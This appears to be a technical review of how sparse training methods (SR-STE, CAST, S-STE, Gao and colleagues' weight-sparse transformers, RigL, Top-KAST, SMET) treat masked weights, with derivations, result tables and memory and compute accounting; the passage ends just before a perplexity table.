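$T$ is the total number of steps. At the start, a selected weight follows only its gradient. Halfway through, the gradient and the decay have equal coefficients, and by the end only the decay remains. The decay is constant in size rather than proportional to the weight, and it drives the selected weights so close to zero that the final pruning does no measurable damage. Learned scaling factors compensate for the loss of total weight size.

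One of Huang and colleagues' two arguments against SR-STE is that masked weights are unreliable when they return. When they ran an SR-STE model with all its stored weights switched on, its perplexity got worse rapidly during training. But this test is harsher than normal re-entry because it switches on every masked weight at once, while SR-STE switches on only a few.

Their other argument is that a proportional pull suppresses large masked weights too strongly and small ones too weakly. The mask then mostly changes among weights too small to matter. They tracked a random sample of weights and found:

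| | SR-STE | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of active weights | 0.095 | 0.142 |
| Average size of a weight when its mask entry flips | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| Average point of the last flip, as a share of training | 46.6% | 16.9% |

Under SR-STE, a typical flip involved a weight only 6% as large as the average active weight, compared with 75% under CAST. The SR-STE flips therefore do little useful exploration, but they probably cause only small jumps in the output.

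With similar amounts of computation, CAST reached a perplexity of 5.58 on LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 5.74 for SR-STE and 5.78 for retraining with a fixed mask. The dense model's perplexity was 5.12. After training on 40 billion tokens instead of 7.5 billion, CAST reached 5.21.

Those comparisons also include the effect of distillation, which CAST uses and the other two don't. A better test keeps distillation and changes only how the mask learns:

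| Method | LLaMA-2-7B | OPT-125M | GPT-2 124M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | 5.79 | 29.90 | 32.74 |
| SR-STE | 5.67 | 29.45 | 32.61 |
| CAST | 5.56 | 28.32 | 31.24 |

CAST does clearly better on all three models. But it differs from SR-STE in its forward pass, its decay schedule and the form of its pull, so we can't tell from the test which change helps. The constant pull probably isn't enough by itself, since it did slightly worse than the proportional one on Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-18.

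### Masks that fade out

A mask entry can shrink gradually from 1 to 0. *Training Recipe for N:M Structured Sparsity with Decaying Pruning Mask* (Kao, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2022) gives masked weights an entry of $\beta^d$, where $\beta = 0.9$ and $d$ increases by one every 1,000 steps. The network uses about 48% of a masked weight's stored value after 7,000 steps and about 1% after 44,000, and eventually the entry becomes exactly zero.

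Masked weights keep receiving gradient updates during this period because they still contribute to the output. By the chain rule, their gradient is the dense gradient times $\beta^d$, so it shrinks along with their contribution. Their stored values undergo no special decay. Once the mask entry reaches zero, their gradient is also zero, as under gating with storage.

Kao and colleagues tested this on a translation model, sparsifying only its feed-forward layers. They compared it with SR-STE and with a method that keeps the mask binary but reduces the number of active weights in stages, from 15 in every group of 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. The table gives translation accuracy, which was 0.747 for the dense model.

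| Final pattern | SR-STE | SR-STE after 20,000 dense steps | Staged binary mask | Fading mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:16 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 1:32 | 0.707 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| 1:64 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.711 |

About half of the fading mask's advantage at 1:16 disappears when SR-STE also starts with dense training. The staged binary mask matches or nearly matches the fading one, so the gradual increase in sparsity explains most of the remaining improvement, and the fractional mask entries add little. The differences are small enough that repeated runs might change the ranking.

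For speed, Kao and colleagues recomputed the SR-STE mask only every 1,000 steps. Recomputing it every 100 steps changed accuracy by at most 0.001.

### Pruning without a jump

Soft-thresholding removes the jump. It subtracts the pruning threshold from the size of every active weight, so a weight just above the threshold has an effective value close to zero. A weight that returns therefore has almost no effect on the output at first, no matter how large its stored value.

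*Are Straight-Through gradients and Soft-Thresholding all you need for Sparse Training?* (Vanderschueren and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) introduces ST-3, which combines soft-thresholding with the straight-through rule. Every stored weight, masked or not, gets the dense gradient, and masked weights get no special decay. The threshold rises during training until the network reaches its target sparsity. ST-3 also scales up the active weights of each neuron to compensate for the masked ones.

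The comparison with STR, the gated soft-thresholding method of Kusupati and colleagues, bears directly on whether masked weights should get gradients. Vanderschueren and De Vleeschouwer found ST-3 more accurate than STR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when both used the same sparsity schedule and a single threshold for the whole network. The two methods also differ in rescaling, but in an ablation it mattered much less than dense gradients and soft-thresholding. With ordinary hard thresholds, rescaling greatly reduced accuracy, probably because it enlarged the jumps in weight values at the threshold.

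ST-3's results also help explain why the straight-through rule did badly at very high sparsity. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, straight-through training of a ResNet-20 failed with a hard threshold but worked with a soft one. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ST-3's lead over the closest competing methods grew to as much as 5 points at 95% sparsity, the level at which gated methods had beaten two straight-through ones. That margin is less certain than the CIFAR comparison because the competing results come from other papers. Still, dense gradients can evidently work at 95% sparsity if sparsity rises gradually and returning weights don't cause jumps.

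Hu, Zhu and Chen adapted the idea to 2:4 sparsity in S-STE, short for smooth straight-through estimator. For a group of four weights, let $t$ be the third-largest absolute value. The pruning function is

$$S(w_i) = \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\max(|w_i| - t,\, 0)$$

Only the two largest weights can be nonzero after the subtraction. For the group (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7), the threshold is 0.1 and the result is (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6). S-STE then multiplies the result by a constant that brings it as close as possible to the stored weights:

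$$\beta = \frac{w^\top S(w)}{\lVert S(w) \rVert^2} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 1.14$$

This gives effective weights of (0.912, 0, 0, −0.684). In practice, the method computes one constant for each whole weight matrix at the start of training and keeps it fixed. Recomputing the constant at every step made it grow and raised the flip rate late in training.

The next table shows what happens as the second weight grows past the fourth. The input is (1, 2, −1, 0.5), and the soft-thresholded values are listed before scaling.

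| Second stored value | Hard threshold | Output | Soft threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7) | 0.55 | (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7) | 0.55 | (0.5, 0, 0, −0.3) | 0.35 |
| 0.69 | (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7) | 0.55 | (0.21, 0, 0, −0.01) | 0.205 |
| 0.71 | (0.9, 0.71, 0, 0) | 2.32 | (0.2, 0.01, 0, 0) | 0.22 |

The soft threshold in S-STE replaces the jump from 0.55 to 2.32 with a change of 0.015, but it also lets a masked weight affect the output. As the second weight grows from 0.1 to 0.69, it raises the threshold and shrinks both active weights. The straight-through gradient omits this effect, so it is still inexact even though S-STE removes the discontinuity.

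On the oscillating loss $(p_1 - p_2)^2$, soft-thresholding reaches the optimum in one step. Stored values of (0.2, 0.1) give effective weights of (0.1, 0). The dense gradient then moves both stored values to 0.15, which makes both effective weights zero.

### How much S-STE improves on SR-STE

S-STE has no $\lambda$ to tune and no penalty on masked weights, so it avoids both objections to SR-STE. Its advantage in experiments depends on the comparison.

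In translation, S-STE scored 26.11 BLEU, SR-STE 25.84 and the dense model 26.42. On DeiT-small, an image classifier, S-STE's reported accuracy is 2.8 points higher than SR-STE's (78.5% compared with 75.7%), but the SR-STE figure comes from another paper. In Hu, Zhu and Chen's own ablation, ordinary hard-thresholding reached 77.7%, 2 points above that figure, and soft-thresholding reached 78.9%, so the new pruning function probably improves accuracy by about 1.2 points. Adding the scaling constant barely changed that result (78.8%), but it raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.9% when training also used sparse gradients, and it helped in translation too.

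After 4,000 steps of training a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights, S-STE had a loss of 3.433, about halfway between SR-STE (3.474) and dense training (3.395). S-STE had no such advantage in full training runs of smaller models. With 124 million weights, SR-STE finished at a loss of 2.982 and S-STE at 2.984. With 350 million, SR-STE finished at 2.690 and S-STE at 2.713. These S-STE runs also used sparse gradients and 8-bit arithmetic to save computation, which may have reduced accuracy. A well-tuned SR-STE can still be competitive, but finding the right $\lambda$ takes extra work.

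### Work in 2026

The main direct successor to S-STE, *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026), applies the same pruning function to larger language models. The team trained versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Their backward pass doesn't mask the weight gradients, so masked weights keep receiving updates.

Even with soft-thresholding, sparsity raised the final training loss. In the 1-billion-weight model, the loss rose from 2.758 to about 2.785 when one of the two feed-forward matrices was sparse, and to 2.844 when both were. The recommended recipe therefore finishes with dense training, and makes the activations sparse as well during the sparse phase. With 30,000 sparse steps followed by 30,000 dense ones, the loss was 2.755, slightly better than the dense baseline. The larger model used 10,000 sparse and 38,000 dense steps and reached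 1.866, compared with 1.863 for its dense baseline.

Hu and colleagues had already recommended dense training for the last sixth of a run. When training ends with a dense phase, every masked weight eventually becomes active again, so its stored value matters even if the mask would never have kept it. But the finished model is dense, so it gets no speedup from weight sparsity at inference.

Other recent work avoids masking weights. *ELAS*, a 2026 paper on pre-training low-rank language models, applies 2:4 sparsity to activations, the values passed between layers. In Madhyastha and colleagues' tests, 2:4 activation sparsity alone gave a loss of 2.755, with no measurable degradation. If only the activations are sparse, there are no masked weights to update.

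Methods that mask weights differ in how they treat them afterward. *Sparse-BitNet* uses the plain straight-through rule, with no special decay for masked weights in its algorithm. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* removes weights permanently, even under N:M sparsity. It reaches a 2:4 pattern in stages, and each later mask selects only from the weights that are still active. At 37.5% sparsity, for example, half of the groups keep three weights and half keep two.

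## How weight-sparse transformers treat removed weights

The 2:4 methods keep half of the weights, while Gao and colleagues keep as few as 1 in 1,000 in their interpretable transformers. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, classifies this kind of training as interpretability by design.

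The models are GPT-2-style transformers trained to predict Python code. After each dense AdamW update, Gao and colleagues set some weights to zero, leaving the same fraction of nonzero entries in every matrix. Token embeddings and biases are sparse too, but both AdamW moments stay dense.

A removed weight therefore loses its value but keeps its running averages of the gradient ($m$) and squared gradient ($v$). These averages mostly reflect recent steps, because Gao and colleagues use $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The last 20 steps account for about 88% of $m$ and 64% of $v$. By contrast, a stored value under the straight-through rule can accumulate updates for thousands of steps.

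However, zeroing avoids the gradient mismatch because the stored and effective weights are identical after each step, so the dense gradient is exact for the whole network. A returning weight also starts at the size of a single update, which prevents the large jumps that occur when a big stored value becomes active.

### When a removed weight can return

The condition below follows from the published update rule. It is a derivation, and Gao and colleagues do not report measurements of re-entry.

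Let $\theta$ be the size of the smallest weight that survives the current step. Weight decay has no effect on a weight at zero, so a removed weight returns only if its Adam update alone exceeds the threshold:

$$\alpha\,\frac{|\hat m|}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} > \theta$$

For a steady gradient $g$, the averages settle at $g$ and $g^2$, and the condition becomes

$$\alpha\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon} > \theta$$

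The usual $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, which is negligible next to most gradients, so the left side is almost exactly the learning rate $\alpha$ whether the gradient is large or small. A gradient that keeps changing sign can make the update smaller, because opposite signs cancel in $m$ but not in $v$. With the usual $\epsilon$, which weights return therefore depends on how consistently their gradients keep the same sign.

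Gao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, ten million times the usual default of $10^{-8}$. If a weight's gradients are well below 0.1, the denominator in Adam's update is close to 0.1 and the size of the update is about $10\,\alpha\,|\hat m|$. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum, and the update is roughly proportional to the average gradient.

The table gives the proposed update for a removed weight as a multiple of the learning rate. In the last row, the gradient alternates between 0.06 and −0.04, so it averages 0.01.

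| Gradient | Update with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Update with $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Steady 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Steady 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Steady 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Alternating 0.06 and −0.04 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.08 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.001. With the usual $\epsilon$ and a learning rate of 0.002, the proposed update for the weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 is 0.002, so that weight returns. The proposed update for the weight with the alternating gradient is at most 0.0005, so it stays removed. A larger $\epsilon$ shrinks every update, so a designer would normally raise the learning rate to compensate. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.02, the update for the steady weight is 0.0002 and it stays removed, while the update for the alternating one reaches 0.0017 at its largest and that weight returns.

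The larger $\epsilon$ may be useful at extreme sparsity because it limits how many masked weights return by chance. At a density of 1 in 1,000, 999 masked weights compete with each active one. With the usual $\epsilon$, gradients that are pure noise produce updates with a typical size of 0.23 times the learning rate, however weak the noise is. If these updates roughly follow a normal distribution, about 3% of them exceed half the learning rate, or 29 masked weights for every active one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, weak noise produces proportionally small updates.

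The scale of the gradients determines which regime applies in practice. Gao and colleagues clip the root-mean-square (RMS) of the gradient to 1, which reduces large gradients but does not enlarge small ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) retrains a model of GPT-2's size with the same zeroing rule and $\epsilon$, but divides all gradients by their RMS at each step. An entry of RMS size is then about 1, ten times $\epsilon$, so the consistency of its sign matters most. Size matters for entries below about a tenth of the RMS, which could still include most of the weights if a few very large entries dominate the RMS.

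In either regime, Adam limits how large a returning weight can be. Once its running averages have built up, an update at these $\beta$ settings cannot exceed about 1.16 times the learning rate, whatever the gradients. The learning rate in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* peaks at 0.0003, so a removed weight in that run could return only if some active weight in its matrix had shrunk below about 0.00035.

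Keeping the moments makes it easier for a removed weight to return. If the procedure also cleared $m$ whenever it removed a weight, without restarting Adam's correction for zero initial values, each update would contain only a tenth of the latest gradient. For gradients well below 0.1, a weight with a steady gradient would then need a gradient ten times as large to return. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues' attempts to prune the moments made optimization worse.

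### Settings that affect re-entry

The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights, which Gao and colleagues call $L_0$, falls linearly to its target over the first half of training. During this period, a weight can be masked without another becoming nonzero again. Afterwards the number is constant, so a weight is masked only when a previously masked one replaces it.

An active weight that has become useless can therefore stay active for a long time. In the usual form of AdamW, weight decay gradually removes it by shrinking it each step by a fraction equal to 0.1 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.02, an active weight of 0.1 with no gradient would take about 2,000 steps to shrink to 0.0017, the largest update in the example above.

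The learning rate also depends on sparsity. Gao and colleagues multiply an ordinary warmup-and-decay schedule by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the fraction of weights that are nonzero, because they found that sparser models need higher learning rates. Going from a dense model to one with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero raises this factor about 32 times. Without this factor, annealing the density brought no benefit.

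One possible reason is that a neuron with fewer inputs needs larger weights to produce an output of the same size. If it has $k$ similar inputs, its weights must be roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The threshold would then rise as the model becomes sparser, and without a higher learning rate, the updates to masked weights would become smaller relative to it.

The two schedules interact. The next table shows the density and learning rate for a target of 1 in 1,000. The calculations assume that the ordinary schedule falls linearly to zero, and they leave out the warmup. Learning rates are given as multiples of the starting value. The exponential version removes the same fraction of the remaining weights at every step.

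| Share of training completed | Density, linear | Learning rate, linear | Density, exponential | Learning rate, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.1 | 3.2% | 4.2 |
| 45% | 10% | 1.7 | 0.2% | 12.3 |
| 49% | 2.1% | 3.5 | 0.11% | 15.1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 15.8 | 0.1% | 15.8 |
| 75% | 0.1% | 7.9 | 0.1% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 0.1% | 1.6 |

At the end of the linear schedule, density falls from 1% to 0.1% in less than half a percent of the training run, so the procedure removes nine of every ten remaining weights almost at once. The learning rate peaks at the same moment, so removed weights can return most easily just when the procedure may have removed many by mistake. As the learning rate then falls, the updates to masked weights shrink and the mask gradually stabilizes.

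Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, got a slightly better loss with an exponential schedule than with the linear one. Gao and colleagues found it helpful to extend the annealing from 50% to 80% of training for their largest and sparsest models.

However, abrupt removal does not always hurt. A bug in Gao and colleagues' code made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse over relatively few steps mid-training. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse, so they kept the bug. They also tried reducing density rapidly over the first few training steps and reached a similar final test loss, although they generally found that slow annealing helps substantially. A mask chosen that early reflects very little training, so the similar loss suggests that re-entry can repair a poor mask. It could also mean that it matters little which connections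 are kept.

Gradient clipping matters mainly for stability, and Gao and colleagues call it essential. It scales every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so it limits the updates from an unusually large gradient without changing which masked weights have the largest gradients in that step.

The last setting is a minimum of four nonzero weights for each neuron or attention channel, to reduce the number of dead neurons. A neuron can die permanently even though the gradients are dense. If it has no incoming weights, no outgoing weights and no bias, its activation is zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. No error reaches it either, so its incoming weights get none. Once the optimizer's moments have decayed, none of these weights can become nonzero again. With a method that stores the values of masked weights, the neuron can still recover, because an old value can become active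 again if the threshold falls.

The minimum also makes re-entry easier in a neuron that has only four weights left, because a masked weight needs to exceed only the smallest of those four, even if that is far below the threshold for the matrix. Most of the paper's models have neurons with 2,048 inputs, so four weights per neuron is a density of about 0.2%. In a model of that width with a target density of 1 in 1,000, the minimum would largely determine the mask.

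Gao and colleagues have doubts about this setting because it makes the loss worse, has an unclear effect on interpretability, and may keep irrelevant neurons alive that would otherwise die. Many neurons still die despite it. They suggest better ways of reinitializing dead neurons, and they believe their method could explore different masks more efficiently.

### Which alternatives the paper tests

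The paper compares its zeroing rule with one other way of making weights sparse, a smooth approximation to $L_0$ that Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018. That method learns which weights to switch off by adding a differentiable penalty on the number of nonzero weights. At high penalties it often switched off every weight, which stopped training, so Gao and colleagues set a minimum value for the penalty. Even with this change, the smooth method had slightly higher loss than the zeroing rule at every sparsity level on a toy language-modeling task.

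This comparison changes how training selects the mask, so it provides little evidence on whether removed weights should keep receiving gradients. Gao and colleagues report no runs that freeze masked weights or store their values. They mention Jayakumar and colleagues' Top-KAST as an alternative that keeps a full set of weights in memory, but they do not test it.

The smaller circuits in the paper's sparse models therefore show a benefit of sparsity only under this training recipe. The paper offers no evidence on whether another gradient rule would make the circuits larger or smaller.

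Gao and colleagues use an estimator similar to the straight-through one for a different mask, which they learn after training to find the circuit behind each task. This mask determines which neurons and channels to keep. Each has a trainable parameter that a step function turns into 0 or 1, and the backward pass replaces the step's derivative with that of a sigmoid. Learning this mask does not affect how the model's weights were trained.

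### Follow-ups in 2026

The follow-up studies use the same rule or analyze models that others trained with it. Drori's replication copied the training procedure almost exactly, using two-layer models trained on short stories at densities from 1 in 64 to 1 in 500. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) follows Gao and colleagues' convention for weight sparsity and trains three models from different random seeds at every sparsity level. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* keeps the zeroing step but changes the schedule, the gradient scaling and the minimum number of weights, which is one per output row. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests single weights in models from Gao and colleagues and from Drori. None of these studies reports a comparison with frozen or stored weights.

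If researchers compared gradient rules using Drori's circuit search, a smaller circuit would not necessarily mean a more understandable model. All three of Drori's sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, and two of them did on a third. But the circuits often did not reflect how the full model worked. The search even found about 30 nodes that could perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. The ordinary version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10. Drori attributes the problem to the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

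According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the paper's example of closing a quotation used an older model, trained with a method that used several values of $L_0$ at once. That circuit therefore did not come from exactly the recipe described above. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* describes the public repository as containing model weights and lightweight inference code. Drori's code includes training, so it is a more direct starting point for testing other rules.

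## The memory and compute cost of keeping masked weights trainable

A masked weight that is still being trained uses memory and compute but contributes nothing to the output. Gao and colleagues could accept this because they wanted interpretable models rather than efficient ones. For anyone who trains sparse networks to save resources, this overhead can cancel most of the savings.

### Memory for one billion weights

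Large models usually train in mixed precision. The network computes with a 2-byte copy of each weight, and the optimizer updates a more precise 4-byte master copy. Each weight also needs 2 bytes for its gradient and 4 bytes for each of its two Adam moments, which makes 16 bytes in all. A dense model with 1 billion weights needs 16 GB, plus memory for activations. Masking weights does not reduce activation memory.

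The table gives the memory in gigabytes at a density of 0.1, or 100 million active weights. A sparse format must also store each active weight's position, which is assumed to take 4 bytes.

| | Straight-through | Gating with storage | Zeroing after every step | Active weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Master copy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Positions | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
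| Gradients | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Adam moments | 8.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 16.0 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 2.0 |

Neither the straight-through rule nor SR-STE saves anything compared with dense training. Storing the working copy sparsely would lower the total only to 14.6 GB.

The straight-through rule needs 14 GB more memory than a method that stores only active weights. Gradients and moments account for 9 GB of that, and the two copies of the weights account for the other 5 GB. A method that drops the stored values of masked weights but keeps dense gradients and moments, such as zeroing after every step, still needs 11 GB.

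The difference grows with sparsity. At a density of 1 in 1,000, storing only the active weights would take 0.02 GB, while zeroing after every step would still take 10 GB. Gao and colleagues' rule also starts from a dense network, so its peak memory would be at least 16 GB even if the software later stored the weights sparsely.

Gradient memory is easier to reduce than the memory for the moments. A program can compute one layer's gradient, use it and discard it before moving to the next layer, so it never has to hold all 2 GB of gradients at once, but it must keep the moments from one step to the next.

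### The matrix product that stays dense

Two of the three matrix products in each training step involve the weight matrix, so a program can skip its zeros. The third, which gives the weight gradient, contains no weights and stays dense. If each product costs the same in a dense network, a rule that needs the dense gradient at every step costs at best

$$\frac{2d+1}{3}$$

of dense training at density $d$. That is two thirds for a 2:4 mask and 40% at a density of 0.1. However sparse the weights become, the cost never falls below one third.

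Gao and colleagues say the weight gradient will eventually become the bottleneck for their method. Only a small fraction of the gradient's entries matter after each update, but the method has to compute all of them to find those few. They expect the memory problem to be easier, since a program could select the largest entries during the multiplication instead of storing the full result. To reduce the computation, they suggest approximating the selection or spreading the work over many steps.

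Slow annealing adds computation. When density falls linearly from 1 to almost 0 over the first half of training, it averages about 0.25 over the whole run. By the formula above, training would then take half the computation of a dense model of the same size, even with perfect sparse software.

Existing hardware makes the actual compute requirements much higher. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose cores. Scattered zeros usually prevent a program from using the Tensor Cores, and on the general-purpose cores it would have to skip about 94% of the operations to match their speed. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose cores were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. When 1% to 50% of the weights were nonzero, the hardware support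 for 2:4 sparsity gave some speedup, generally less than the theoretical factor of two.

They also found that selecting the largest entries took significant time. PyTorch's standard routine sorts the values, and they got large speedups by searching for the right threshold instead. But they did not use the faster sparse routines in training, because their optimization method still needed dense gradients and moments. They estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and inference.

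In early experiments, they tried keeping moments only for the most important weights. They tested several measures of importance and set the number of weights with moments to various multiples of the number of active weights. At reasonable multiples, this always made optimization noticeably worse. They suggest using an optimizer with fewer or no moments, combining Adam with Adafactor, a related optimizer that uses less memory, or accepting the loss in quality if the savings are large enough.

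### Dense gradients only now and then

RigL computes the dense gradient only when it changes the mask. If it does so every $\Delta T$ steps, Evci and colleagues give the average cost per training example as

$$\frac{3 f_S\,\Delta T + 2 f_S + f_D}{\Delta T + 1}$$

where $f_S$ and $f_D$ are the costs of a sparse and a dense forward pass. The next table compares this with the other options, as a share of dense training. The column for Top-KAST assumes that the weight-gradient product covers twice as many weights as the forward pass.

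| Density | Dense gradient every step | RigL, every 100 steps | Top-KAST | Active weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 50.2% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 1.33% | 1.33% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 33.4% | 0.43% | 0.13% | 0.1% |

At a density of 0.1, the occasional dense gradients add little compute. At 0.001, they account for more than three quarters of RigL's compute. Evci and colleagues note that the interval between mask updates must exceed $1/d$ for total compute to stay proportional to the density $d$, which means more than 1,000 steps at a density of 0.001. A longer interval need not hurt accuracy much. Their ResNet-50 did best with an update every 100 steps but stayed above 73.5% accuracy with one every 1,000.

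For choosing which connections to activate, the occasional gradient seems to be enough. Evci and colleagues compared RigL with SNFS, an earlier method by Dettmers and Zettlemoyer that updates a momentum value for every weight at every step, including the masked ones, and activates those with the largest momentum. With the same distribution of weights across layers, the results on ResNet-50 were:

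| Sparsity | RigL accuracy | RigL training cost | SNFS accuracy | SNFS training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.1 | 42% | 75.2 | 61% |
| 90% | 73.0 | 25% | 72.9 | 50% |

SNFS used up to twice the computation for the same accuracy. It performed as well with only the latest gradient as with its default momentum of 0.9, although averaging over many more gradients, with a momentum of 0.99, helped. Evci and colleagues suspect that single gradients were already reliable because their batches were large (4,096 images). Neither method trains the values of masked weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether accumulating updates in those values is worth the extra memory and computation.

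RigL's memory saving is harder to achieve than its compute saving. In principle, RigL needs only the positions of the largest gradient entries. But Jayakumar and colleagues point out that standard software computes the whole gradient before passing it to the optimizer. To avoid holding a dense gradient, a program would have to compute it one chunk at a time, combine each chunk across all the processors that share the batch, and update a running list of the largest entries. Programmers would also have to rewrite the gradient code for every type of layer.

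RigL's original code had a bug in how it combined gradients across processors. The software automatically combined the gradients of active weights but not those of masked ones, so each processor chose new connections from its own part of the batch. Fixing this raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point. Using the dense gradient therefore also requires communication between processors, which none of the figures above include.

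*[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery* (2021), an independent replication of RigL, reports that some baselines were tricky to check because the gradient and momentum buffers had to be sparse for some methods and dense for others.

### A larger set of weights in the backward pass

Top-KAST gives gradients only to the active weights and the masked weights closest to returning, but it still has to store the frozen values of the rest. Jayakumar and colleagues propose keeping all the values in main memory, where the CPU would pick the largest and send them to the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the training).

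A model with 1 billion weights that uses 10% of them in the forward pass and 20% in the backward pass would need at most 4 GB of accelerator memory by the accounting above. The frozen values would take another 3.2 GB of main memory, which is much cheaper than accelerator memory. Moving weights between the two takes time, but the method doesn't have to reselect weights at every step. At 90% sparsity, ResNet-50 reached 73.03% accuracy with reselection at every step and 73.18% with reselection every 100 steps. The differences at 80% and 95% sparsity were just as small.

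One ablation tests how long masked weights need gradients. In a 32,000-step run at 90% sparsity, all masked weights received gradients until updates to them stopped at a chosen step.

| Updates to masked weights stop after | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | 68.26 |
| 5,000 steps | 72.05 |
| 16,000 steps | 74.14 |
| 32,000 steps (never) | 74.65 |

Blocking the gradients from the start led to a loss of 6.4 points, much larger than in the comparisons with gradual pruning, where the network began dense. But keeping the gradients during the second half of training added only half a point. A designer could therefore drop the gradients and moments of masked weights halfway through and lose little, although peak memory would stay the same.

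Masked weights may not need a gradient at every step either. When a random tenth of all weights is added to the backward pass at each step, a masked weight gets a gradient about once every nine steps. This reached 74.76%, as good as updating every masked weight throughout training. It did worse at 95% sparsity, perhaps because each masked weight then gets a gradient only once every 19 steps.

Most masked weights never become active, so their updates go unused. With 20% of the weights in the forward pass and 50% in the backward pass, only about 5% of the weights that began outside both sets ever became active, most of them early in training.

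Giving gradients to only some of the masked weights hurts performance more in language models. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a Transformer-XL model with 80% sparsity reached a perplexity of 19.8 when all masked weights received gradients and 21.3 when the backward pass included only 40% of the weights. The dense model reached 18.3.

### The cold-start problem

A method that stores moments only for active weights has none for a weight that returns. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* that this can destabilize language model training. They trained LLaMA-style models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text, using RigL and SET, an older method that activates connections at random. Every 100 steps, each method dropped a fifth of the active weights and activated the same number of others.

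The training loss spiked after each mask change and then recovered, which slowed progress over the whole run. Dropping weights without activating new ones caused no spikes, and keeping the Adam moments of the returning weights greatly reduced or removed them. So the missing moments cause the spikes, not the mask change itself. The spikes were larger with more weights changed at once, less frequent changes and bigger models.

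The cause is a mismatch inside Adam. Suppose both moments are zero when a weight returns and its first gradient is $g$. At the usual settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the moments become

$$m = 0.1\,g, \qquad v = 0.001\,g^2$$

Adam's correction for averages that start at zero depends on the number of steps since training began, so late in training it has vanished. The size of the first update is therefore

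$$\alpha\,\frac{0.1\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.16\,\alpha$$

whatever the size of the gradient, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. An established weight usually moves by less than one learning rate, because its gradients partly cancel.

If the gradient stays constant, the updates keep growing for about 12 steps because $m$ adjusts much faster than $v$. The following table, calculated from Adam's formulas, shows the updates as multiples of the learning rate.

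| Steps since the weight returned | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_2 = 0.999$, step count restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.53 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1 |

The problem almost disappears with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the value that Gao and colleagues use. Xiao and colleagues used 0.999 throughout, so a lower $\beta_2$ might have prevented many of their spikes without using more memory.

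In Gao and colleagues' transformers, missing moments would cause the opposite problem. As described earlier, updates would be too small for a removed weight to return easily.

### SMET and its results

Xiao and colleagues call their repaired method SMET, short for Sparse Memory-Efficient Training. It activates connections at random by default and keeps gradients and moments only for active weights. Each returning weight gets its own step count, starting from 1, so that Adam's correction works again and the first update is no larger than the learning rate. The weight's learning rate also rises linearly from zero over 10 steps. SMET multiplies the learning rate of the whole model by $1/\sqrt{d}$, the same factor Gao and colleagues use.

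The table gives validation perplexity for a LLaMA model with 350 million weights after 20,000 steps, or 2.6 billion tokens.

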